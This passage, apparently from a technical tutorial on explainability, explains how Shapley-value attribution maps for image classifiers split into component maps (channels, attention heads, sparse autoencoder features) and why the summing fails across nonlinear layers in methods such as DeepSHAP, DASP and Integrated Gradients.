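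## Choosing components and reading their maps

Component maps add up to the class map if the weighted components add up to the logit, apart from a constant, on every masked image. The components can therefore be the network's own channels, the contributions of its attention heads, or features defined by a researcher. This choice doesn't affect the class map, but it determines what the component maps show and how easy they are to read.

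### Channels and single neurons

The simplest components are the inputs to the final layer, which need no extra training. In a convolutional network, these are usually pooled channels, each the average of one feature over a grid of positions. A finer split treats each channel's value at each position as a separate neuron. With 2,048 channels and a 7×7 grid, this gives 100,352 neurons, each with 1/49 of its channel's weight.

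However, a single unit often has no clear meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar found this even in networks designed to have meaningful units. For each of two image sets, handwritten digits and simple shapes, they trained 120 variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The training encouraged each number to follow a single property, such as position or size. They then mapped each number with Gradient Shap, a fast gradient-based approximation of Shapley values. Stronger encouragement made the maps of different numbers more alike on the shapes (a rank correlation of 0.43 between strength and similarity) and only slightly less alike on the digits (−0.15). One explanation is that different properties can depend on the same pixels, as when an object's position and size both show at its edges.

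This supports their label-free importance, the single map that weights every component by its value on the full image, because merging the component maps loses little if nobody can read them separately. They tested the method on three networks trained without class labels: one that removes noise from digits, another that reconstructs heartbeat recordings and a third that learns from unlabelled photographs. Masking the highest-ranked inputs changed the components much more than masking random inputs.

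They also compared four networks trained on images of digits: three trained without labels, each on a different task, and one classifier. The correlations between their maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, about the same as the correlation between where two people look in a picture. The derivation covers Shapley values, but these experiments used faster methods, such as integrated gradients and Gradient Shap.

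### Attention heads

Vision transformers can be split into larger units. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so the final vector is the sum of everything the layers added. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, which are separate attention calculations, and over the tokens that each head reads.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) use this structure in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* to split the image vector of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its image vector with a text vector for each class, made from a sentence such as "An image of a dog". Apart from length normalisation, the score for each class is the dot product of the two vectors, so the text vector acts as the final-layer weights. If head a adds m(a) to the image vector and class c has text vector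 t(c), the head contributes t(c) · m(a) to the score.

The researchers tested which parts of the models matter by replacing the parts' contributions with their averages over the ImageNet validation images. In the medium-sized of the three models, replacing all the MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, reduced accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Among the attention layers, only the last four had a large effect.

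They then described each of the 64 heads in those four layers with sentences from a pool of about 3,500, choosing those that captured most of the variation in the head's output. When they kept only the part of each head's output that 60 sentences could express, and replaced everything else with averages, accuracy was still 72.77%. Some heads seemed to specialise in colours, shapes, numbers of objects or places.

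This was useful for a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, such as water birds on land. Replacing the contributions of the location heads with averages raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%, while the best of five random choices of ten heads reached 57.7%. In the largest model, however, removing the location heads raised accuracy on that combination only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

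The heat maps in this research show each token's direct contributions, summed across heads and layers, rather than Shapley values. Computing them takes a single run of the network. On 4,276 photographs, they overlapped with the objects' outlines better than the best earlier method (54.5% against 47.5%). But a token in a late layer already contains information from other patches, so a bright token doesn't show which pixels produced its value. To make a Shapley map of a head, one would record t(c) · m(a) on every masked image, after any normalisation, and treat that value as a component.

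Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, applied the method to five other transformers. They found that several heads often encoded the same visual feature, and that in the larger networks some features were clear only in several components together. They separated out between 65 and 156 components, depending on the network, and kept everything else as a single term. A set of head maps must also include such a term to add up to the class map.

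### Concept directions and sparse autoencoders

If a concept is spread over several channels, a weighted sum of them may be a better component. For example, 0.8 × channel 5 + 0.6 × channel 9 might respond to ears more reliably than either channel alone. Such a sum is called a direction. Because Shapley values are linear, its map is the same weighted sum of the channels' maps and takes no new evaluations.

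A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions, often many more than there are channels, and describes each image with only a few of them. If h is the list of components entering the final layer, the autoencoder approximates it as a constant d(0) plus a weighted sum of directions d(j). The weight a(j) is the activation of feature j, and most activations are zero. The approximation leaves a reconstruction error, e, so the exact equation is

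h = d(0) + Σ a(j) × d(j) + e, summed over all features j.

Taking the dot product with the class weights w(c) and adding the constant b(c) gives the logit:

z(c) = b(c) + w(c) · d(0) + Σ a(j) × ( w(c) · d(j) ) + w(c) · e.

The final-layer weight of feature j is w(c) · d(j), and the error term, w(c) · e, is one more component with its own map. Suppose a patch has an attribution of 1.2 on the "dog" map, and its attributions through all the features add up to 0.9. The other 0.3 comes through the error, so a report that omits the error map leaves out a quarter of the patch's attribution.

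The activations usually involve a ReLU or a rule that keeps only the largest ones, so they aren't fixed combinations of the original components. Additivity still holds because e is defined as whatever the features leave out on each masked image. The stored components are enough to calculate both a(j) and e without running the network again. The error may be larger on masked images if the autoencoder was trained only on whole ones, so it is worth checking there.

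*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) removes the error term by changing the network. It inserts an autoencoder without biases and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers, so the logit depends only on the features. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points. As with other self-explaining networks, the maps describe the new network, not the original.

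FaCT doesn't use Shapley values either. It is built from B-cos layers, whose output can be written as W(x) × x, where the weights W(x) depend on the input x. Multiplying the weights of successive layers gives one overall weight for each input value, and a pixel's contribution is the sum of its values times their weights. The pixel contributions add up to a feature's activation, and the feature contributions add up to the logit. For example, a "yellow" feature in an early layer contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit for one image. But the weights are computed for the complete image and would change if a pixel were hidden, so a pixel's contribution doesn't show how the score changes when that pixel is revealed.

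To test whether a feature responds to similar things in different images, the researchers described the highlighted pixels with vectors from another vision network and measured how similar the vectors were. After subtracting the similarity expected from random highlighting, the score was 0.37 for FaCT's features and 0.09 for ordinary channels. In a study, 38 volunteers also found the features easier to interpret than the channels. For early-layer features that were hard to interpret from example images alone, adding the pixel maps raised the rating by about half a point on a five-point scale. Deleting features in order of their contributions reduced accuracy faster than deleting them in order of other importance measures.

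The players can also be autoencoder features instead of components. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model. Three attribution methods agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between them. But the size of a feature's SHAP value correlated at only about 0.28 with the effect of changing that feature, and its sign did not reliably predict the effect's direction.

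This is a reason not to treat agreement between methods as proof. However, some disagreement is expected, because the SHAP values explained a separate sentiment classifier, while the experiment measured the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". For a component entering a final linear layer, the effect on the logit is known exactly, because setting the component to zero subtracts its weight times its value.

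### Different parts with the same sum

There are many ways to split the same logit. In the three-pixel example, the logit is 2 × h(1) − h(2) + 0.5. We can replace the two components with their sum and difference:

s = h(1) + h(2) and t = h(1) − h(2).

With weights of 0.5 and 1.5, s and t give the same logit, because 0.5 × s + 1.5 × t = 2 × h(1) − h(2). The map of s is (½, 1, ½) and the map of t is (½, 0, −½). After weighting, the maps from the two splits look quite different.

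| Weighted component | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × h(1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 × h(2) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum of these two | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 × s | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 × t | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Sum of these two | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Pixel 2 has opposing effects in the first split but contributes only through s in the second. Pixel 3 has only a negative part in the first split but both a positive and a negative part in the second.

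The same can be done with any number of components. If M is an invertible matrix, the components M h with the weights (Mᵀ)⁻¹ w give the same logit as the components h with the weights w, because

( (Mᵀ)⁻¹ w ) · ( M h ) = w · h.

The network and the game determine the class map, but the component maps also depend on the choice of components, called the basis. A claim such as "Pixel 2 lowers the logit through h(2)" is therefore true only relative to a basis, so a report should state which basis it uses.

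Some bases are easier to justify than others. The channels entering the final layer often come from a ReLU, which acts on each channel separately, so they are units of the network's own computation. The difference t is not such a unit, and unlike those channels it can be negative. But the most convenient basis can depend on the class. For example, the "cat" logit from earlier is h(1) + h(2), which is just s.

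Label-free importance depends on the basis too, because it uses the components' own values as weights. For h(1) and h(2), it gives the map (½, 1, ½). If we double h(2), its value on the full image becomes 2 and its map becomes (0, 1, 1). The label-free map is then (½, ½, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (½, 2½, 2). The "dog" map doesn't change, because halving the final-layer weight of h(2) compensates for the doubling. Rotating or reflecting the basis doesn't change the label-free map, because rotations and reflections preserve dot products.

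### When large parts cancel

A small attribution on the class map can be the sum of large opposing parts. Suppose a patch of grass raises the "dog" logit by 3 through a component for lawns and lowers it by 3 through a component for grazing animals. Its attribution on the class map is zero, the same as for a patch that affects neither component, but its attributions on the two component maps are not zero.

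A poor choice of basis can also produce cancellation. In the three-pixel example, suppose we use h(1) and u = h(2) + 10 × h(1) as the components. The logit is then 12 × h(1) − u + 0.5, and the weighted maps are (6, 6, 0) and (−5, −5.5, −0.5). They still add up to (1, 0.5, −0.5), but pixel 2 now appears to have two large effects that almost cancel. This happens because u is nearly a multiple of h(1). The maps of two autoencoder features with almost the same direction can show the same pattern.

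It helps to report three numbers for each patch: the total of its positive parts, the total of its negative parts, and their sum. For pixel 2, these are 1, −0.5 and 0.5 with the original components, but 6, −5.5 and 0.5 with h(1) and u. Cancellation that persists in several reasonable bases is more likely to reflect something about the network.

Sampling noise makes these totals too large. Suppose a patch has no effect on any of 2,048 components, but each weighted attribution has a standard error of 0.01. The average size of an error is then about 0.008, so the positive parts add up to about 8 and the negative parts to about −8. To avoid this, one can use half of the sampled orders to decide which components are positive or negative for the patch, and the other half to calculate both totals. The errors then tend to cancel. Grouping similar components before separating positive from negative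 parts also helps.

### Directions chosen for their relevance

One way to choose a basis is to look for directions that matter to the class. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) do this at a middle layer of the network in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*. They rotate the features into a new basis and then rotate them back, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Between the two rotations, they divide the new directions into subspaces and make a map for each. They optimise the rotation so that each subspace is highly relevant to the prediction in some images. For one basketball photograph, the four maps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball.

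Some of their maps use Shapley values, estimated from 25 orderings of 16×16 patches with a grey baseline. The others use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer according to their contributions. For the main tests, they used 50 ImageNet classes and learned separate subspaces for each class from 500 training images.

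They scored the maps by removing the highest-ranked patches of all four maps at the same time and tracking the output. A lower score means the output fell faster. These are the results for one version of VGG16, an older convolutional network.

| Split | Shapley values | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| No split, one map | 5.54 | 5.97 |
| Random subspaces | 2.96 | 4.07 |
| Channels grouped by labelled concepts | 3.30 | 3.36 |
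| Relevant subspaces | 2.52 | 2.81 |

Most of the improvement over a single map comes from how the test works, since four maps can remove up to four times as many patches per step. Random subspaces are a fairer comparison. With Shapley values, the relevant subspaces scored 2.52 and the random ones 2.96, a clear but modest gain based on only ten images per class.

The Shapley maps of the subspaces generally don't add up to the ordinary Shapley map. The layers after the split are nonlinear, so Chormai and colleagues approximate each subspace's effect by using the full image's weights for every masked image. A split at the final layer doesn't need this approximation, so its maps add up exactly.

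They also present weak evidence that cancellation makes class maps worse. With LRP on the same VGG16 network, a map of only the most relevant direction scored 5.36, better than the full map's 5.97. They suggest that negative signals in the full map hide features that matter a little. But the full map scored better in four of the other five combinations of network and method, including both that used Shapley values.

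A more practical result concerns the class "carton", for which the network had learned to rely on Chinese-character watermarks. One of the four LRP maps isolated these watermarks. When the researchers added watermarks to a quarter of the test images from similar classes, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the unusually high contributions of that map's subspace from the logit restored 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. Retraining the final layer on watermarked images restored 4.8 points but required making such images first.

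### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) also uses the final-layer weights, but it adds up the features themselves instead of their Shapley maps. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives the formula. If A(k, p) is the value of channel k at grid position p, then

CAM(c, p) = Σ w(c,k) × A(k, p), summed over all channels k.

In a network with average pooling over P positions, component h(k) is the mean of A(k, p), so the logit is b(c) plus the mean of the CAM values. Software enlarges the grid of CAM values to the size of the image and draws it on top. Computing the map takes only one run of the network.

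CAM credits positions in a late layer, while a summed Shapley map credits pixels. Enlarging CAM's grid to the size of the image places each position's credit on the pixels directly beneath it, but the evidence can come from another part of the image, as it can with ProtoPNet's enlarged grids.

Suppose the three-pixel network has a grid of two positions. The first channel is 2 at the left position if pixels 1 and 2 are both visible, and the second is 2 at the right position if pixel 2 or 3 is visible. All other values are zero. Averaging over the two positions gives h(1) and h(2) as before. For the full image, the CAM values are 4 on the left and −2 on the right, with a mean of 1. These values don't show that pixel 2 affects both positions. The two positions' contributions to the logit, 2 and −1, can also serve as components. Their Shapley maps are (1, 1, 0) and (0, −½, −½), which add up to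 the class map.

CAM values are still closely related to Shapley values in a different game, where the players are grid positions. If we hide a position by setting its features to zero, the logit is a linear function of the positions, so the Shapley value of position p is exactly CAM(c, p) / P. Cai proves a related result for Grad-CAM, which replaces the final-layer weights with average gradients and so works with more kinds of network. At the layer just before average pooling, Grad-CAM's values before its last step are Shapley values for a linear approximation of the chosen output. The last step sets negative values to zero, so the final map doesn't show which regions lowered the score.

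If nonlinear layers follow the grid, the positions can interact and the shortcut no longer works. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Shapley values of the positions by sampling orders. It replaces hidden positions with the average of the feature map and explains the probability of the class. Only the layers after the grid have to run again for each coalition, so each evaluation takes much less computation than a full run. But it samples 10,000 orders, so a 14×14 grid still takes about 2 million of these shorter runs.

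The Shap-CAM paper tested its maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16 by keeping only the highlighted parts of each image. The class probability fell by 28.0% on average, against 31.5% for Score-CAM, the best competitor, and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. The methods hardly differed in how much of the map fell inside the object's bounding box, with 40.45% for Shap-CAM and between 39.95% and 40.16% for the others.

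Shap-CAM replaces each hidden position with its channel's average, so in a network with average pooling, hiding every position leaves the pooled values and the output unchanged. By efficiency, the attributions then add up to zero, however high the output is. A baseline of zero avoids this. As with HarsanyiNet, hiding a position is not the same as hiding the image patch beneath it, even with a suitable baseline.

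## Why summing fails across nonlinear layers

Component maps add up to a class map because the final layer is linear. Most networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as softmax, ReLU and the multiplications inside attention layers. If such a step lies between the components and the output, the weighted sum of their maps is generally wrong, even when every component map is exact.

### A sigmoid changes the ranking of pixels

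Suppose a two-class network computes the three-pixel logit z and converts it to a probability with a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The logit takes only three values on the eight masked images, so the probability does too.

| Logit | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.818 |

Lowering the logit from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the probability by 0.245, while raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the probability by 0.195, because the sigmoid is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. Averaging over the six orders gives the map (0.220, 0.098, −0.122). Pixels 2 and 3 had attributions of equal magnitude on the logit map, 0.5 and −0.5, but pixel 3 has the larger magnitude on the probability map.

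Scaling the logit map by 0.195 gives the correct total, but the two pixels are still tied in the result, (0.195, 0.098, −0.098).

In this small example, reweighting the components happens to work. The probability map is exactly 0.440 times the map of h(1) minus 0.245 times the map of h(2). Whenever h(1) is 1, pixel 2 is visible and h(2) is also 1, so only three of the four combinations of the components occur, and a constant and two weights are enough to match any three values. Another image would need different weights, and when more combinations occur, usually no weights work.

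The error shrinks when the logit varies little, because a short stretch of the sigmoid is almost straight. With all the logits a tenth as large, the probability map is (0.0250, 0.0125, −0.0125), which is the logit map scaled down. Real logits often move by several units as an image is revealed, so it is rarely safe to assume that the variation is small.

Anyone who wants a probability map can apply the sigmoid or softmax to the stored logits of each masked image and then compute the Shapley values. This takes no new evaluations of the network.

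### A ReLU can leave nothing to explain

Now suppose a unit computes ReLU(h(1) − h(2)). The difference is 0 or −1 on every masked image, so the unit always outputs 0 and its map is blank. Subtracting the component maps gives (½, 0, −½) instead. This map is wrong even though its attributions add up to 0, which matches the change in the output.

A single component is enough to show that reweighting can't help in general. Let z be 3 when only pixel 1 is visible, −2 when only pixel 2 is visible, 1 when both are and 0 when neither is. Its map is (3, −2). After a ReLU, the four values are 3, 0, 1 and 0. Pixel 1 now adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, while pixel 2 adds 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives the map (2, −1), which is not a multiple of (3, −2).

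### Normalisation makes components depend on each other

CLIP and similar networks usually divide the image vector by its length before taking the dot product with a text vector. The length depends on which patches are visible, so the division isn't linear.

Suppose the text vector is (1, 0) and revealing a patch changes the image vector from (3, 0) to (3, 4). The raw dot product is 3 both times, which would give the patch an attribution of 0. But the patch adds something that the caption doesn't mention, which increases the image vector's length from 3 to 5. The normalised score therefore falls from 1 to 0.6, and the correct attribution is −0.4.

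The remedy is to divide each component by the length of the whole vector on the same masked image before mapping it. The first component then goes from 1 to 0.6 and the second from 0 to 0.8. With weights of 1 and 0, the changes sum to the correct value, −0.4. If the score compares two images and the players include patches of both, even the dot product is nonlinear, because it multiplies two quantities that change with the mask.

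Layer normalisation causes the same problem, because the mean it subtracts and the standard deviation it divides by change with the mask. With two components, the normalised values are −1 and 1 (in some order) if the components differ, and both 0 if they are equal. (Software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the three-pixel network normalised h(1) and h(2) before applying its weights of 2 and −1, the logit would be −2.5 on the four masked images where the components differ and 0.5 on the other four. Its map would be (1.5, 0, −1.5) instead of (1, 0.5, −0.5), so pixel 2's attribution would fall from 0.5 to 0. Keeping the mean and standard deviation fixed at their values for the full image would make the step linear, but the map would then be for a different function.

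### Shapley values have no chain rule

The chain rule gives the derivative of a whole network from the derivatives of its layers, but Shapley values don't generally combine this way across nonlinear layers. Dividing the output among the units of the last hidden layer, then dividing each unit's share among the units before it, and so on down to the pixels, can give different results from computing the pixels' Shapley values on the whole network.

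Two pixels are enough to show the problem. Let x1 and x2 be 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, and let

a = x1 × x2, b = x1, y = a × b.

At the last layer, y requires both a and b, so each gets ½. Unit a passes ¼ to each pixel, and b passes its ½ to pixel 1. Adding these shares gives the map (¾, ¼). But y equals 1 only when both pixels are visible, so the true Shapley values are (½, ½).

The layer-by-layer calculation goes wrong because a and b share pixel 1. It includes a case where b is missing while a is present, which no masked image produces. HarsanyiNet, the network of AND gates from Chen and colleagues, avoids the error by tracking which locations feed into each unit. A unit that combined a and b would have the receptive field {1, 2}, with pixel 1 counted once, and each pixel would get ½.

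Layer-by-layer maps can differ from the Shapley values even when no two units share an input, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of x1 × x2 × x3. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first and then by x3, the map is (¼, ¼, ½). If it starts with x2 × x3, the map is (½, ¼, ¼). The Shapley values are ⅓ each. So two networks that compute the same function get different maps, and inputs with identical roles get different shares. These maps are the Owen values for the two groupings, where the arrangement of the layers determines the groups, rather than anyone's choice of regions. The Deep ShapNets of Wang and colleagues also combine attributions layer by layer, which is why they lose the exactness of the shallow version.

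### DeepSHAP's layer rules

Several methods go through the hidden layers anyway because this is fast. The best known is DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced alongside KernelSHAP. It builds on DeepLIFT, an older method that compares every unit's value on the image with its value on the baseline and passes the differences back to the pixels. DeepSHAP produces the whole map in a single backward pass. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses it to locate faulty neurons.

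Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, work out what its two rules approximate. Take a unit that outputs g(z), where z is a weighted sum of inputs x(i) with weights w(i). If z′ and x′(i) are the baseline values, the Rescale rule gives input i

( g(z) − g(z′) ) / ( z − z′ ) × w(i) × ( x(i) − x′(i) ).

The fraction is the average slope of g between the baseline and the image. The rule gives the exact Shapley value of z, the only input of g, then splits that value among the unit's inputs as if the unit were linear. For the earlier ReLU with inputs of 3 and −2, the slope is 1, so the rule gives (3, −2), but the Shapley values are (2, −1).

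The RevealCancel rule groups the positive inputs separately from the negative ones, computes exact Shapley values for the two groups, then divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their inputs. With one positive and one negative input, it gives the exact Shapley values, (2, −1). Within a group, it makes the same kind of error as Rescale. If two pixels add 1 and 3 to z and the unit computes ReLU(z − 1), the Shapley values are (0.5, 2.5), but both rules give (0.75, 2.25). These errors are in addition to those caused by the lack of a chain rule.

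The original DeepSHAP used the average training image as its baseline. The 2019 version by Chen and colleagues instead averages separate maps for many reference images.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, prove that DeepSHAP's attributions have the correct total at every layer. The rules guarantee this, so a correct total is not evidence that a DeepSHAP map is accurate. They also extend the method to chains of different models. In one test, a convolutional network extracted features from handwritten digits, and decision trees used those features to identify zeros. When they removed the top 10% of pixels, DeepSHAP did about as well as sampled Shapley values and took roughly a tenth of the time or less. They recommend DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest instead running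 a method that satisfies the axioms until it converges, or using an interpretable model.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested DeepSHAP on a network with hand-set weights, so the correct attributions were known. The 17-layer network counts the pixels of several colours and predicts the most common one. Pixels of the predicted colour raise its probability, and pixels of competing colours lower it. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed the test when signs were ignored but failed when positive and negative pixels were tested separately. On photographs, it also gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This fits the same pattern but is weaker evidence, because the correct attributions for a photograph are unknown. A DeepSHAP map is therefore a poor basis for claims about which regions lowered a score.

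### DASP's random coalitions

Ancona and colleagues note that the chain rule fails, so their method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), avoids passing attributions backwards through the layers. It estimates the network's average output over random coalitions of each size, once with pixel i visible and once with it hidden. The difference, averaged across all sizes, is the pixel's Shapley value.

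DASP gets these averages by passing means and variances through the layers, as it did for the prototype maps. Suppose k of n other pixels are visible at random and the baseline is zero. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the n products of pixel value and weight, a first-layer unit's weighted sum has

mean = k × μ and variance = k × σ² × (n − k) / (n − 1).

DASP treats this sum as normally distributed. A linear layer then applies its weights to the means and its squared weights to the variances, and formulas give the mean and variance after a ReLU or max pooling.

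DASP's approximation is to treat the units as independent and normally distributed. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that units inside a network aren't independent, because they receive the same earlier outputs. Suppose two units always have equal values, with a standard deviation of 1. Their difference is always 0, and so is the ReLU of the difference. If they were independent and normal with the same mean and standard deviation, the ReLU would average about 0.56. DASP has no random error, but more computation can't remove this bias.

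Testing every coalition size for d pixels takes about d² evaluations, which is 2.5 billion for a 224 by 224 image. Using only K sizes reduces this to K × d, and each evaluation takes about twice as much computation as usual because it computes a variance along with each mean.

Ancona and colleagues measured DASP's errors on three small networks:

- one that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 inputs, for which they computed exact Shapley values with 262,144 evaluations per prediction
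- one that looks for short patterns in DNA sequences of 200 letters
- one that recognises handwritten digits of 784 pixels, for which long sampling runs on 50 images, about 6 million evaluations in four hours, stood in for the exact values

On all three, DASP came closer to the Shapley values than DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients or occlusion. Sampling methods needed many more evaluations to match its accuracy, and on the digits KernelSHAP did worse than plain permutation sampling. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate paired and leverage-score sampling, the networks were tiny by today's standards, and the original method has no rules for attention or layer normalisation.

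### Integrated Gradients as an Aumann–Shapley value

Integrated Gradients avoids the chain-rule problem by changing the game. It doesn't reveal pixels one at a time. It fades the whole image in from the baseline and adds up each pixel's effect along the way:

φ(i) = ( x(i) − x′(i) ) × ∫ ∂f/∂x(i) dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α × (x − x′) and α running from 0 to 1.

This is the Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value to players that can join a little at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the connection by dividing each pixel's change from baseline to image into m small steps and treating every step as a player. As m grows, the pixels move from baseline to image at about the same rate in nearly all random orders. For a smooth function, the Shapley values of each pixel's steps then add up to its Integrated Gradients attribution.

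Derivatives obey the chain rule, so an Integrated Gradients map depends only on the function the network computes, not on how its layers are arranged. Integrated Gradients also satisfies linearity, so its component maps add up through a final linear layer just as Shapley maps do. But its values measure something different from Shapley values. For the network with a = x1 × x2 and b = x1, the three approaches give three different maps.

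| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer sharing | ¾ | ¼ |
| Integrated Gradients | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ |

The output is x1² × x2, where x1 and x2 are the brightnesses of two pixels. Halving x1 cuts the output to a quarter, while halving x2 cuts it only to half. But the Shapley calculation uses only the brightnesses 0 and 1, where x1² equals x1, so both pixels get the same value.

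Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ a lot, though neither is wrong. For the minimum of two inputs that rise from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, because it limits the output along the whole path. The Shapley values are ½ each, because neither input raises the minimum alone. Sundararajan and Najmi report 2.5 and −1.5, which doesn't fit their own definition. For the ReLU with inputs of 3 and −2, Integrated Gradients gives (3, −2), since z rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the ReLU never cuts anything off. The Shapley values also reflect the image with only pixel 2 visible, where the ReLU cuts −2 to 0.

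With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses darker versions of the photograph as inputs, while Shapley coalitions are patchworks of real and black pixels. Someone worried about unnatural inputs may therefore prefer Integrated Gradients, but finding out what happens when parts of the picture are missing requires Shapley values.

### Between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) combines Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. The method shuffles the pixels into a random order, divides them into equal groups and fades in one group at a time, using Integrated Gradients within each group. When the maps are averaged over all orders, a single group containing every pixel gives Integrated Gradients, and groups of one pixel give the Shapley values for a fixed baseline. The averaged map approaches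 the Shapley values as the number of groups grows.

To save time, MMBS samples the orders and estimates each group's effect from a single gradient at a random point in the fade. The time below is for one order on the researchers' graphics card, with every colour value in the photographs treated as a separate player.

| Network | Revealing players one at a time | MMBS, 8 groups | MMBS, 64 groups |
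|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, clothing images | 0.33 s | 0.014 s | 0.20 s |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 696 s | 0.23 s | 1.9 s |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 6,064 s | 0.28 s | 2.2 s |

For ResNet-50, using 8 groups is about 3,000 times as fast. Computing a map still requires many orderings, and the 1,024 that the researchers used take about four minutes.

Error was the squared distance from a reference map divided by the reference's squared size, so a perfect match scores 0 and a blank map scores 1. The reference maps, for 40 clothing images, came from ordinary permutation sampling with 10,000 orders. With 8 or more groups and as many orders, MMBS had an error close to 0. With one group, which is Integrated Gradients, the error stayed above 1.1, so a blank map would have been closer to the Shapley values.

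The accuracy on photographs is less certain. Ordinary sampling was so slow that the reference maps used only 100 orders for ResNet-50 and 30 for the transformer, far too few to converge. A second test compared MMBS with its own 128-group results. The error stopped changing noticeably at 16 groups for the transformer but only at 64 for ResNet-50, which suggests that using 8 groups leaves some bias in ResNet-50 maps. With 64 groups, 1,024 orders take about half an hour.

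Deleting the highest-ranked pixels first made the output fall faster with MMBS maps than with Integrated Gradients maps on all three networks. In a test of five baselines on ResNet-50, MMBS did better in all five combinations where the map and the deletions used the same baseline, but in only 12 of the 20 others. For example, Integrated Gradients did better when the map used a black baseline and the deletions used a white one.

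Schut and colleagues prove that MMBS satisfies linearity for any sample, so component maps add up exactly if they share the same orders and random points. Efficiency holds only on average. For example, if a ReLU's input rises from −2 to 1 and the random point is halfway, at −0.5, the gradient there is 0, so the estimate is 0 even though the output rises by 1. A correct total is therefore a more useful check on convergence for MMBS than for DeepSHAP. However, component maps take a lot of compute because each component needs its own backward pass.

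### How to detect the mistake

The quickest way to check whether the component maps add up is to read the code between the stored components and the output. If that code contains a nonlinear step, such as dividing by a vector's length or a standard deviation, the components have to be stored after that step.

If the code is hard to follow, you can use the stored masked images to check for a nonlinear step. For each one, you can add up the components with the final-layer weights, add the constant and compare the result with the output. In the example of ReLU(h(1) − h(2)), the image with only pixel 3 visible gives −1 for the sum and 0 for the output. A single mismatch larger than rounding error shows that there is a nonlinear step. The weights have to come from the network, because weights fitted to one image's masked versions can match by chance, as 0.440 and −0.245 did for the sigmoid.

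A mismatch doesn't always make the map wrong, because the even part of the output has no effect on Shapley values. Comparing the summed map with one computed directly from the stored outputs shows how much the mismatch changes the map. If the two disagree, only the direct map explains the output.

DeepSHAP and similar methods leave no masked images to compare. To test them, one can use a baseline that matches the photograph at all but 12 pixels. The other pixels are then null players, and exact Shapley values for the 12 take 4,096 evaluations, or about four seconds at 1,000 per second. Comparing these values with DeepSHAP's for the same baseline shows DeepSHAP's errors, including any wrong signs. A method that fails this test is unlikely to do better on a whole image of 50,000 pixels, but passing doesn't guarantee accuracy there, because many more pixels interact.

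## Checking a finished map

The numbers in a finished map may be far from the true Shapley values, or they may be accurate but of little use for understanding the prediction. Accuracy is worth checking first, because objections to what Shapley values mean are irrelevant if the map doesn't contain them.

### Is the map close to the Shapley values?

The quickest check is the efficiency gap, which takes two evaluations:

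gap = Σ φ(i) − ( v(all players) − v(no players) ), with the sum over all players i.

If the attributions add up to 4.2 when they should add up to 5, the gap is −0.8. Permutation sampling, KernelSHAP and FastSHAP build the correct total into every map, so their gap is zero unless the code has a mistake. A zero gap from these methods isn't evidence that the map is accurate, because shuffling a perfect map's attributions among the patches would also leave the gap at zero. The check is more informative for methods that don't fix the total, such as MSR, MMBS and a trained explainer before its correction.

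The next check is whether independent runs agree. One can split the sampled orders into two halves, make a map from each and calculate the correlation r between them across patches. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, then

r = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

Each half's map then correlates with the true values at √r, and the average of the two maps correlates with them at √(2r / (1 + r)). For example, if the halves correlate with each other at 0.5, their average correlates with the true values at about 0.82. A few very bright patches can dominate r, so it helps to compare the patches under discussion separately.

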